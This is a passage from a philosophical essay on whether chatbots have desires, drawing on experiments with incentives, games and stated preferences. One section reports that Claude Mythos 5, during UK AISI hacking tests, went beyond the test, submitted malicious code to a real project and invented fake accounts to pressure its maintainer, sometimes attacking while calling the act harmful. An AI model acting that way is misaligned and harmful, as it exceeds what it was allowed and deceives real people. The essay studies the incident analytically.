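Nahum and colleagues' results are closer to Zhou and Ackerman's when they did offer prizes. A promise of $1,000 raised the chatbots' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task that carried it, but rewards and encouragement had mixed effects on their work. Discouragement reliably made the work worse, though one of the discouraging prompts included the words "no point in trying hard", which is nearly an instruction not to try. The effect of threatening the chatbots with *losing* money is harder to explain as instruction-following, since the threat improved performance and effort more than the promise did in every model but one.

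Some of the reports may also repeat what people write about themselves. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do certain tasks. Participants expected a typical person, but not a typical AI system, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The chatbots reported high motivation to volunteer, although they can't do the physical work.

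Games test action better than questionnaires do, because a player's choice determines what everyone receives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to chatbots' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games, when players have no later rounds to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the chatbot would get for itself. The size of the errors about its partner's share and about harm to the environment varied with the game and the chatbot.

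Stated preferences carry over to some behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Donation advice is perhaps the easiest kind of behaviour for a stated preference to influence, because it also expresses what one thinks best.

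### An attack that the model called harmful

Chatbots also give moral opinions, but in July 2026 one model's behaviour fell well short of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

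Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

This looks like judgement without motivation. The usual example is a depressed man who doesn't answer his sister's letters, but he does nothing. Mythos 5 went to some trouble to do what it had called harmful, so it is more like Sinhababu, who watches television at two in the morning while telling himself to go to bed. A Humean can explain both cases in the same way. On this account, Mythos 5 believed the act was harmful, but any desire to avoid the harm was weaker than its desire for something else.

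One of the two assumptions behind the comparison is that saying an attack would harm people amounts to judging it wrong. Pinkerton, who helped the textile company intimidate the union, knew he was harming people. A philosopher who thinks moral beliefs motivate action could say that Mythos 5 likewise knew about the harm but made no moral judgement.

The other assumption is that the model had the belief about harm in mind while it was attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reasoned that its targets were simulated people in the test. If it believed this, it didn't think it was harming anyone, and its behaviour matched its judgement. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI researchers who weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

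But Järviniemi and colleagues say the model's justifications for concluding that the people were simulated are invalid. If the model reached that conclusion because it was convenient, its "belief" depended more on what it was trying to do than on the evidence, which isn't how a state with the mind-to-world direction of fit should behave. The excuse would also be weak evidence that the harm mattered to the model, since an agent indifferent to harm would need no excuse. It is weak because a model may write excuses only because training has made them a normal part of such reasoning, and the excuse may not have affected what it did next. The evidence for judgement without motivation is strongest where a model says during the run that the people are real, and attacks anyway.

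The test conditions help to explain why the attacks happened. Axios reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ones. AISI had also switched off the usual filters, and it says that the public doesn't get models in these conditions. These conditions do less to explain why the model's answers about harm made so little difference to the attacks.

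Something was directing the model's behaviour, whatever the model believed. It submitted code and invented people to vouch for it, two quite different ways of getting the same code accepted. One would expect this flexibility from a state that met Ward's criterion for a directive representation. The aim seems to have come from the task AISI set rather than from any preference the model had stated.

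### Can a goal from a prompt be a desire?

Some philosophers think a goal of this kind can be a desire. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that certain language agents already have beliefs and desires according to several leading theories. In these agents, a surrounding program stores goals, plans and observations as text and gives them back to the language model when the agent has to act.

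Goldstein is more cautious about language models in general. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that these models represent the world, but that nobody yet knows whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. They consider two theories of belief and desire. One is interpretationism, the view that a system desires whatever goals its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A coding agent fits this view well, because it divides a task into steps, writes code, runs the tests and changes its plan when something fails.

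Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. A coding agent gets its goals from the user's prompt. It also starts each session with no memory of the last. Finally, as Raphaël Millière has argued, post-training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt rather than one organised set of goals.

The first two difficulties are less serious than they look. A goal that someone else supplied can still direct an agent, just as a list written by his wife can direct a shopper, and a man who forgot everything overnight could still want lunch the next day. The third is serious, because interpretationism needs goals that explain a wide range of actions, and competing tendencies might explain the same actions better.

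It is closely related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. A small change in how a user words a question can make a language model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model's outputs as different means to a single end. They suggest two replies.

One possible explanation is that every session produces a new agent. On this view, the agent playing chess on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that Monday's agent was writing. This would explain Zhou and Ackerman's results, since the agent writing the essay needn't want what the agent answering the questions wanted. But it would also make questionnaires nearly useless for predicting what a chatbot will do at work. The instability in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also differs somewhat from the kind Goldstein and Levinstein describe. The chatbots' choices were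 very consistent as long as the researchers kept asking the same kind of question, but those choices had no detectable effect on the writing.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its outputs vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. The exhortation results fit this well, since the chatbots wrote better when the prompt demanded it. The AISI incident fits less well, because the model's behaviour didn't please AISI. A defender could say that the model was trying to complete the task as written and misjudged what its user would welcome. But the proposal explains nothing if any behaviour can count as a failed attempt to please the user.

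Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists, who hold that a desire is an internal state with the right role, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. Researchers could start with the incentive experiment. They could look for a pattern of activity that varies with a chatbot's ranking while it chooses between outcomes, then check whether the same pattern appears when one of those outcomes is the prize for an essay. If it doesn't appear, the chatbot isn't evaluating the prize the same way when it writes. If it does appear and the essay is no better, the chatbot ranks the outcome highly but, at least in its writing, does nothing to bring it about.
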